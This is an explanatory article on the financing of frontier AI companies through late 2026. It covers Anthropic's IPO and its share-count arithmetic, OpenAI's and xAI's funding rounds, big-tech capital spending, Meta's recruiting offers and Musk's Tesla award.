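# The AI investment boom: valuations, pay packages and expectations of superintelligence

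## How AI companies are financed and valued, and how their staff are paid

The AI investment boom is the flow of money, very large even for the technology industry, into companies that develop artificial intelligence and into the chips and data centres they run on. A few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are at the centre of the boom. They train the most capable general-purpose models, and several say their goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded only in 2021. Its shares began trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at more than $1 trillion.

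Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because US law required it to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not yet published one, so most figures for OpenAI come from press reports.

### Why the companies need capital, and where they get it

To train a frontier model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on text, images and code, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts and solves problems well. The company pays for this before the model earns anything. Every answer to a user also takes chip time, so costs rise with use far more than they do for ordinary software. Training models and answering users both require data centres, which take years to plan, build and connect to power, so a company has to commit to capacity long before it knows how many customers it will have.

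In its share filing, Anthropic called its work one of the most "capital-intensive endeavors in history", as quoted by ABC News in *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Computing power is its biggest cost. That cost fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, according to *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026) by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University.

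Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It also had $895.4 billion in compute commitments, which are contracts that bind a company to pay for computing capacity in future years, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Some such commitments are less firm than others. In *Anthropic, Amended*, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted $213.8 billion that either carry termination rights or depend on a supplier's own financing, facilities or approvals.

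Young companies usually raise money in private funding rounds, selling new shares to investors they choose. A stock-market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), opens the sale to the public. Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion, before fees, in its IPO (Anthropic, 2026). Large technology companies can also fund AI with profits from search, cloud computing or chips. They pay for their own AI work and buy stakes in other laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion payable at once and the rest dependent on milestones.

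AI companies also borrow money. Lenders receive interest but no share of later profits, so the owners keep their full stakes, though the company owes the money even if the business fails. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), one set of notes worth $42 billion, which covers Anthropic's rent on Broadcom chips, carries 9% interest that is added to the balance instead of being paid in cash. A balance growing at 9% a year doubles in about eight years. With convertible notes, the investor lends money and can later take shares instead of repayment.

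### Valuations, revenue and spending

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, so a few buyers can set it even if most shares are never sold. Dina found in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026) that private trades in Anthropic stock in July 2026 implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, although almost no holder would sell.

A private company's valuation is usually quoted post-money, which means it includes the cash just raised. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so investors valued the existing business at $900 billion.

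Run-rate revenue takes recent sales, usually one month's, and scales them up to a year. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of roughly $81 billion at the end of October 2026, equivalent to about $6.75 billion a month, according to its filing as cited by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. When a company is growing quickly, its run-rate revenue is higher than what it actually earned over the past year, and the figure doesn't account for any later slowdown.

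No accounting standard defines what a run rate includes. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had been scaling up OpenAI's figure to compare the two. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in several suppliers of AI computing fell by between 3% and 8% on the day in October when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated for weeks before that.

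Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years records $10 billion of capital expenditure now, then deducts $2 billion from its profits in each of the five years. A company that rents the same chips records no capital expenditure and pays for them as it uses them. This is why, as Damodaran points out, Anthropic's commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on future compute barely show in its cash-flow statement or balance sheet. Anyone comparing it with a company that owns its data centres has to include those commitments.

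### From future profits to a share price

A share entitles its owner to a slice of the company's future profits, whether the company pays them out or reinvests them. Money due later is worth less than money in hand, partly because an investor could earn a return on it in the meantime and partly because it may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require to make up for both. At 10%:

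- $100 of profit due in one year is worth 100 ÷ 1.10 = $90.91 today.
- $100 of profit due in ten years is worth 100 ÷ 1.10¹⁰ = $38.55 today.

A company's value to an investor is the sum of the present values of the profits that the investor expects it to make in each future year. (Strictly, analysts discount the cash left after investment rather than profit.) Dividing that value by the number of shares gives a price per share.

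A company's valuation is more sensitive to investors' assumptions when its profits are further in the future. If investors accept an annual return of 8% instead of 10%, the present value of $100 due next year rises by 2%, and that of $100 due in ten years rises by 20%. Differences in expected growth also compound. A company growing at 30% a year is about 14 times its starting size after a decade, while one growing at 35% is about 20 times its starting size. If profit margins stay the same, those five extra percentage points raise the tenth year's profit by almost half. These assumptions matter little for a water utility, whose profits in ten years will probably be similar to today's, but nearly all of a frontier AI company's price depends on profits in later years.

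Estimates of Anthropic's value differ by about tenfold. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026) that Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion, assuming its yearly revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036. The same article gave his range as $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. The research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth $144 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*.

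Changing one assumption can greatly lower an estimate of what an AI company is worth. PitchBook (2026), a data firm that covers private markets, calculated that the $965 billion valuation needed a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%, along with very large revenue in 2030. With a margin below 35%, its estimate of fair value dropped by 70% to 81%. Next year's revenue matters nearly as much. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated a buyer's ten-year return at a price of $2 trillion, which the press was reporting in October, if revenue grew as fast as it did in Alphabet's best ten years. The buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year if next year's revenue were $193 billion, but only 2.2% to 4.5% if it were $82 billion, which is less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond.

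Some finance academics conclude that trying to value AI companies is hopeless. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion*, suggests that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion estimate probably comes down to whether the analyst assumes 3% or 3.5% growth in perpetuity. That is an exaggeration, because the value of a profit that grows forever is next year's profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a 10% discount rate, the extra half point of growth adds about 8%. It would add 50% only if the discount rate were 4.5%. But he is right that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and for a company as young as Anthropic they are mostly guesses.

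### Pay in shares

Staff at these companies receive a salary and, commonly, an equity award of shares or options, which they usually earn over several years or by reaching set targets. An engineer who receives 10,000 share units over four years gets 2,500 shares a year, worth $207,500 at Anthropic's listing price of $83. An option gives the holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an option to buy at $20 is worth $63 when the share trades at $83, and nothing if the share falls below $20.

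Such awards save the company cash and give people a reason to stay until they have earned the shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since each new share reduces the percentage of the company they own. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news site's reading of the prospectus, lists options on 1.77 billion shares and another 1.07 billion shares promised as units. At $83 a share, the units alone come to about $89 billion. While a company is private, its staff hold this wealth largely on paper, because they can sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale.

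### One price range, two valuations

These promised shares are also one reason news reports disagree about what a company is worth. Anthropic offered shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November. The cover gave no valuation, so reporters calculated one. Reuters multiplied $78 by the outstanding shares and got $1.02 trillion, the figure in The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Dina gave $1.4 trillion at the same price. At $78 a share, these valuations imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares respectively. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in circulation by midday. The lowest uses the smaller share count and a price of $74, the middle of the offered range.

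The larger count is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company has yet to issue to staff and holders of convertible notes. Dina attributed the gap to stock options and restricted shares, but these account for only a little over half of it. Bot Mutiny started from the 13.09 billion shares in the filing's summary, added all the options and units, and reached 15.9 billion shares, or a valuation of $1.24 trillion.

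Most of the remainder belongs to Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows from the final prospectus that Amazon holds notes with a face value of $6.2 billion that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Because Amazon's ownership is capped at 12%, only 293 million of those shares were issued at the listing. The other 1.55 billion remain notes for now, so the lower count excludes them. The rest consists of shares that Anthropic owes under a promise to match donations and shares it has held back from acquisitions. At the final price of $83, the sum is as follows.

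| Shares | Billions | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the listing | 13.22 | $1.10 trillion |
| Amazon's remaining convertible notes | 1.55 | $0.13 trillion |
| Options, share units, donation match and acquisition holdbacks | 3.37 | $0.28 trillion |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 | $1.51 trillion |

For someone deciding whether to buy, the fully diluted count is the better guide, because most of the claims it includes will become shares if the price holds up, and profits will then be divided among all of them. The outstanding count correctly shows who owns the company today, though even that figure is not quite settled. It includes 847 million shares that an Anthropic subsidiary holds for the company's Public Benefit Fund. Accounting rules exclude those shares, which lowers the valuation to $1.03 trillion. The choice between the two counts changes the valuation by 37%, compared with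 12% for the rise in price from $74 to $83.

### Superintelligence, transformative AI and bubbles

Transformative AI is AI that has a large and lasting effect on living standards, through economic growth or through danger to human survival. Superintelligence is defined by what a machine can do rather than by its effects on people, so either could arrive without the other. AI well short of superintelligence might still speed up growth a great deal if firms adopted it everywhere, while a superintelligent system with too few chips to run on might change little for years. Anthropic was making a claim about transformative AI when it told prospective shareholders that AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates".

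However, AI could transform the economy and raise living standards without earning shareholders much, because competition between laboratories could pass nearly all of the gain to customers. If the danger described in the definition came about, no company's shares would be worth much.

A speculative bubble is a period when prices exceed what expected future profits justify because buyers count on reselling at a higher price. A later crash does not prove there was a bubble. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, $1 trillion is a fair price, even though buyers will lose everything nine times out of ten. These buyers differ from buyers in a bubble in their reason for paying, which is hard to observe.

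People who agree on AI companies' accounts can still disagree about the boom, and they hold roughly four views of it. Some regard the share prices as a reasonable bet on transformative AI, worth making at modest odds because the payoff would be so large. Others think ordinary business growth can justify the prices, with no upheaval in the wider economy. Sceptics see a speculative bubble. The fourth view, which is more about spending than share prices, is that each company builds because it fears falling behind its rivals more than it fears building too much. This view is compatible with any of the other three.

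## How much money has gone in and which companies hold it

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised about $500 billion between March 2025 and November 2026 in the ten deals below. Anthropic and OpenAI raised $404 billion of that.

| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation (post-money unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
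| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | about $230 billion (press reports) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX (listing) | $75 billion | above $1 trillion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI (first part of a round) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion before the new money |
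| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing and private placement) | $119.5 billion | $1.51 trillion fully diluted |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic published the November amounts, and US securities law makes it liable for misstatements in its prospectus. OpenAI announced its March 2026 round, but the terms of its autumn round come from what unnamed people told reporters. Some of the money has also only been promised. Amazon pledged $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, agreeing to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only if certain conditions are met.

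### Anthropic's private rounds and its listing

Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold in the fourteen months to May 2026. Most of the increase came from investors paying more for each share, since the three rounds after March 2025 brought in $108 billion while the valuation rose by more than $900 billion. The steepest rise was between February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion including the money they had just put in, and May, when they valued it at $900 billion before adding any more.

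Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June. At the time, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that three American companies might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had done on a US exchange. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed, but OpenAI has not.

Investors first expected Anthropic to be valued at about $2 trillion in its IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). When the company set its price range on 10 November, Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, reported a target of up to $1.02 trillion, far below the $1.5 trillion discussed earlier. Much of the gap between those two figures comes from the choice of share count, since the same share price gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.4 trillion. Share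 count doesn't fully explain the drop from $2 trillion, because even the fully diluted valuation was only $1.51 trillion at the final price of $83 a share.

Demand turned out stronger than the November range implied. Anthropic priced its shares $5 above the top of the range and increased the number on sale by about 19%, to 980 million, as The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) recounts. That produced the $81.3 billion in the first headlines, already more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The total then grew in two steps:

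- The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price. They used all of it, which took the offering to $93.5 billion.
- Seven companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought 313 million shares privately at $83, for $26.0 billion.

These add up to the $119.5 billion that Anthropic announced when the deal closed. About $2 billion of it went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock, so the company took in roughly $117.6 billion before fees. It had raised $141 billion before the listing, which brings its total since 2021 to about $259 billion. The seven private buyers all sell chips, memory or computing capacity, so some of their money will probably come back to them as sales.

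### How Anthropic's shares have traded

The shares began trading on 19 November, and their price has swung widely since. The table multiplies prices from the first two weeks by the two share counts from the previous section, 13.22 billion outstanding and 18.14 billion fully diluted.

| Date | Price | Outstanding shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
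| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.41 trillion | $1.93 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.60 trillion | $2.20 trillion |

On the first day of trading, Anthropic's share price fell from $111.50 to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). It closed 17% above the offer price, although the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on that exchange, lost 2.3% that day. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, includes the low and the rebound. On 4 December the shares rose for a seventh day running and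 reached $124.17, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨，盘中创上市新高，将于12月21日纳入纳指100*.

Press valuations of Anthropic from its first week of trading are misleading to compare because they use different share counts. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the outstanding shares. A day later, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, valued the company at $1.6 trillion, which fits only the fully diluted count at a share price of about $88. Together, the two reports suggest a gain of $300 billion on a day when the shares fell.

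Between the low in the week of 23 November and the close on 3 December, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation rose by about $856 billion, slightly more than investors thought OpenAI was worth in March. News about Anthropic's business alone cannot have changed anyone's estimate of its profits in the 2030s by that much in under two weeks. The way the shares trade is probably part of the explanation, since the public offering covered only 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the fully diluted total.

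Index funds also have to buy shares in any company that joins their index, in proportion to its weight and whatever the price. Anthropic was due to enter an index run by MSCI on 1 December and will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that SpaceX got in under the same accelerated rules. More than $800 billion follows the Nasdaq-100, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates that funds tracking the index will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic stock, including $4.5 billion for the Invesco QQQ fund. At $121 a share, $6 billion would buy about 50 million shares, or 4% of the public offering.

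Holders of up to 303 million restricted shares and other securities could be free to sell from 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). At $121 each, these would be worth about $37 billion, six times the expected index buying. Some holders will keep their shares, but the early December price comes from a market in which most of Anthropic's owners have not yet been able to sell. Two early backers, the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed, each held a stake worth about $25 billion at the end of the first week, according to Dina.

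### OpenAI's two rounds in 2026

OpenAI raised more in one private round than Anthropic did in its public offering. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, announced $110 billion of investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Other investors brought the total to $122 billion by the end of March, which gives the valuation of $852 billion once the new money is included. The first three companies supplied 90% of the round. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power, on which it spends much of the money.

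OpenAI's autumn round went less well. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Some investors objected to the price, and in October the valuation fell to $1.25 trillion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. The round was led by Coatue, an American investment firm, and by investors from the United Arab Emirates, who were also discussing a separate deal to supply computing capacity. By the end of October AI shares were falling, some investors had reduced their commitments, and the target was down to about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

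OpenAI had received about $11 billion of its new funding round by 6 November. A Bloomberg report, relayed by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*, cited people familiar with the deal who named Coatue and T. Rowe Price, a large fund manager, among the investors in this first part. They named SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz among those in the wider round, and expected the rest of the money within weeks. It had not arrived by the start of December, when OpenAI gave investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown any interest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*.

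The amount OpenAI has collected is uncertain. CNBC put it at $15 billion on 12 November, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated that figure, but the Financial Times still gave $11 billion on 1 December. Both could be right if CNBC counted signed promises as well as cash. The $11 billion figure is safer because two news organisations arrived at it three weeks apart, and one specified that the money was in the bank.

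Reports of a "cut" valuation can mislead in the other direction. The $1.25 trillion excludes new money, so it is 47% above the $852 billion at which the March investors bought in, which gives them a large gain on paper. But demand at that price was limited in the autumn. OpenAI found buyers for about half of the $20 billion it wanted, and for little more than a third of its original target. A private price is also less well tested than a public one. Investors in private rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company fares badly. Valuing every share at the preferred price therefore overstates what the ordinary shares are worth.

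Even the full $20 billion would cover only about 3% of the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI told investors in February it aimed to spend on computing by 2030. The round was described to investors as a bridge to a stock-market listing, for which OpenAI filed confidentially in June. The planned date has kept changing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a month later that the timing was wrong. By December the Financial Times was reporting a plan to list in the first half of 2027.

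### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, which makes rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service, became an AI company by acquisition. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in another share deal, which valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

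Four months later the combined company went public and raised $75 billion, the largest listing in history until Anthropic's. This let Musk's companies raise money for AI from public markets without investors having to buy xAI on its own. Combining the companies also made it much harder to tell what investors think xAI is worth. xAI made up a fifth of the combined value at the merger, and SpaceX's rocket launches and satellite subscriptions have little to do with superintelligence. Counting the whole $75 billion as AI investment would therefore overstate the boom, but some of it should count because SpaceX can spend the proceeds on xAI's data centres. Without SpaceX's listing, the ten deals come to $424 billion.

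The valuations of xAI in Musk's two mergers also deserve some caution, because he controlled both the buyer and the company it bought each time. The $230 billion valuation from January 2026 is a better guide because outside investors agreed to it.

### Companies with a founder, an aim and little to sell

A few start-ups have raised billions on the reputation of the people who run them. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had released nothing since the first round. Gross left for Meta a few months later,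 a setback for a company whose valuation depends so heavily on its founders.

Thinking Machines Lab had a product to sell sooner. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched the lab in February 2025, promising AI that people could adapt to their own needs. By July, before it had released a product, it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, a record for a first funding round. In October 2025 it released Tinker, a specialist tool that lets researchers retrain existing open models without managing the chips themselves.

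Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for more than a decade, started AMI Labs on the premise that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. The company is working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, when it was still some way from having products.

The three companies raised about $6 billion between them, a small sum relative to the whole boom and a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in November. Investors can't justify Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion price by its customers, so they must be betting on what its founders will invent, on a sale to a larger company, or on a later investor paying more. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have substantial revenue, so an investor can buy their shares without any view on superintelligence.

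### Spending by the four largest technology companies

In addition to the start-ups' funding, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the ten deals raised in twenty months.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $131 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | about $118 billion | no calendar-year forecast |
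| Alphabet | about $91 billion | $180 to $190 billion |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $125 to $145 billion |

The three companies with calendar-year plans expected to spend $505 billion to $535 billion in 2026, over 70% more than the $294 billion they spent in 2025. The four rows are not strictly comparable. Microsoft's $118 billion includes some leased equipment and combines four quarters from two financial years, because its financial year ends in June. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment. None of the companies publishes a precise figure for AI alone, though all four say AI is the main reason for the increase.

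For years these firms paid for this kind of spending out of profits. That is becoming harder even for the richest. Axios reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion to support its AI construction.

Adding this spending to the start-ups' funding would overstate total investment in AI, because some of the money would be counted twice. When Anthropic raises money and rents a data centre that Google has built, the same chips are counted once in Google's capital expenditure and again in the funding Anthropic spends on rent. Capital expenditure is the better measure of how much equipment is being installed, while funding rounds show who is taking the risk that nobody will want it.

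### How concentrated the money is

Venture investors worldwide put about $300 billion into start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, according to the data firm Crunchbase, and $242 billion of that, roughly 80%, went to AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alphabet's self-driving car business, Waymo, together raised $188 billion, which left about $112 billion for all other start-ups.

OpenAI's $122 billion round distorts that quarter's figures. Without it, AI's share drops to about two thirds, which is still unusually high. Much of this money is also venture capital only in a loose sense. Venture capital firms traditionally pool money from pension funds and endowments and spread it over dozens of young companies, expecting most to fail. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI doesn't fit that pattern. The figures therefore reflect a few very large companies buying into a few others more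 than they reflect how ordinary venture funds choose their investments.

The stock market is concentrated too. Late in 2025, JPMorgan counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A narrower list would produce a much smaller share, because the 30 include firms such as Microsoft that would be enormous even without AI. Still, a saver with an ordinary index fund has a large holding in companies whose prices depend partly on AI, whether or not they chose them. The quick entry of Anthropic and SpaceX into the indices adds two more such companies.

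### China for comparison

Chinese AI start-ups have raised far less money. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both train general-purpose models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Anthropic's November sale raised a hundred times as much as the two listings combined. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, raised $500 million at the end of 2025 at a reported valuation of $4.3 billion, about an eighth of Safe Superintelligence's valuation eight months earlier.

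Start-up funding understates China's investment in AI, because companies there pay for much of the work themselves. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models caused American technology shares to fall in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund that financed it. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon alone spent well over twice that amount in 2025.

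## The largest pay packages and what they imply

Press reports of record pay in AI cover three quite different arrangements. Meta offered researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to leave other laboratories. Tesla and SpaceX promised Elon Musk shares that he receives only if the companies reach very high targets. Anthropic's founders and early staff hold shares that were worth little when they got them and have risen in value with the company. Meta's offers are the best guide to what employers expect from AI, because they show what one company was willing to pay at the time for a particular person's work.

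### Meta's offers to researchers in 2025

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. Wang replied with a long memo. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) gives the memo's first principle as "talent density", meaning that a laboratory needs few people, but they have to be the best.

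In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the whole company at about $29 billion, and put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The $14.3 billion went to Scale's many shareholders, including Wang, and was not his pay.

Zuckerberg and Wang then recruited from OpenAI, Google, Apple and smaller laboratories. These are the offers that drew the most attention.

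| Recruit | Reported offer | Period | Conditions and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers (at least ten offers) | up to $300 million each | four years | over $100 million in the first year; Meta called such reports false |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million | four years | up to $100 million in the first year |
| Ruoming Pang | over $200 million | several years | depended on milestones |
| Andrew Tulloch | up to $1.5 billion | at least six years | needed top bonuses and extraordinary share gains; he refused |
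| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues | $100 million signing bonus | on joining | Beyer called it "fake news" |

OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* summarises WIRED's report on the offers to OpenAI staff. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* describes the condition on Pang's package, and Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collects the figures for Deitke, Tulloch and Beyer.

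Meta has published none of these contracts. The best-supported figure is $100 million, because Meta partly confirmed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later told employees that the company had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation, not as a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. He said these offers were for a small number of leadership roles. Zuckerberg disputed many of the published numbers without giving his own.

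The $1.5 billion figure is much less reliable. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* described a package of about $1 billion that could reach $1.5 billion if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta's spokesman called this "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising. Because the $1.5 billion assumes large future gains, it can't fairly be compared with Deitke's $250 million, which would also be higher if it included five years of strong stock gains.

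Recruits got a signing bonus, a salary and Meta shares, but accounts differ on how quickly the shares vested. WIRED's sources said the first year's stock vested immediately, while DeepLearning.AI's article describes grants that depend on performance and can take longer than the usual four years to vest. Both could be true of the same contract if the later shares vested more slowly. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later DeepLearning.AI article, adds that Meta compensated recruits for the shares they gave up at their old employers. That may explain part of the large first-year payments, since a senior OpenAI researcher could have forfeited tens of millions of dollars by leaving.

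### Who stayed at Meta

At least eight people left Meta's new division within two months of its creation, according to Morris (2025), in *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*, although some of them were long-serving staff. The departures that followed included several of the best-known recruits:

- Pang went to OpenAI after about seven months, as Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* relates. OpenAI had pursued him for several of those months.
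- Jiahui Yu, who came from OpenAI and helped set up Meta's core research team, left in August 2026 to start a company. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) carries a $100 million price tag for him in its headline, but the article only infers that he was probably one of the people offered that much.
- Tulloch turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 and joined a few months later on terms that nobody has disclosed. In September 2026 Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he was going, having waited until Meta launched its Muse assistant. The Wall Street Journal named his next employer as Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed it when The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* appeared.

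So Meta paid less than the headline totals. If Pang's $200 million had accrued evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in seven months. He may have kept more if his first-year stock vested immediately, or less if he had not yet reached his milestones.

Meta also kept hiring. Luke Metz joined in August 2026, after moving from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI earlier that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In October, Wang's division released Muse Wonder, the first of its models that Meta considers to be at the frontier, and Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in November. The spending produced a competitive laboratory, but it took more than a year, and Meta lost some of the people it had paid the most to hire.

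### Musk's awards from Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla's shareholders approved a new award for Musk in November 2025, with more than 75% of the votes. It covers 423.7 million shares in twelve equal blocks, each about 1% of the company, and gives him ten years to earn them. For each block, Tesla has to reach the next market value on a list and meet one more operating target. It can meet the operating targets in any order. Tesla's proxy statement lists the targets.

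- **Market value:** $2 trillion, then every $500 billion up to $6.5 trillion, then $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion.
- **Products:** 20 million vehicles delivered since the company began, 10 million active subscriptions to its driving software, 1 million humanoid robots delivered and 1 million robotaxis in commercial service.
- **Profit:** yearly adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $50 billion, $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion, $300 billion and $400 billion. The $400 billion level counts as three targets if Tesla reaches it in three separate periods.

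Musk also has to cover $334.09 for each share, roughly the price when the board made the award. At a market value of $8.5 trillion, the twelve blocks would be worth $1.02 trillion, or about $878 billion after subtracting that amount for every share. Even shares he has earned don't vest for at least seven and a half years, and he must still be a senior executive at Tesla when they do.

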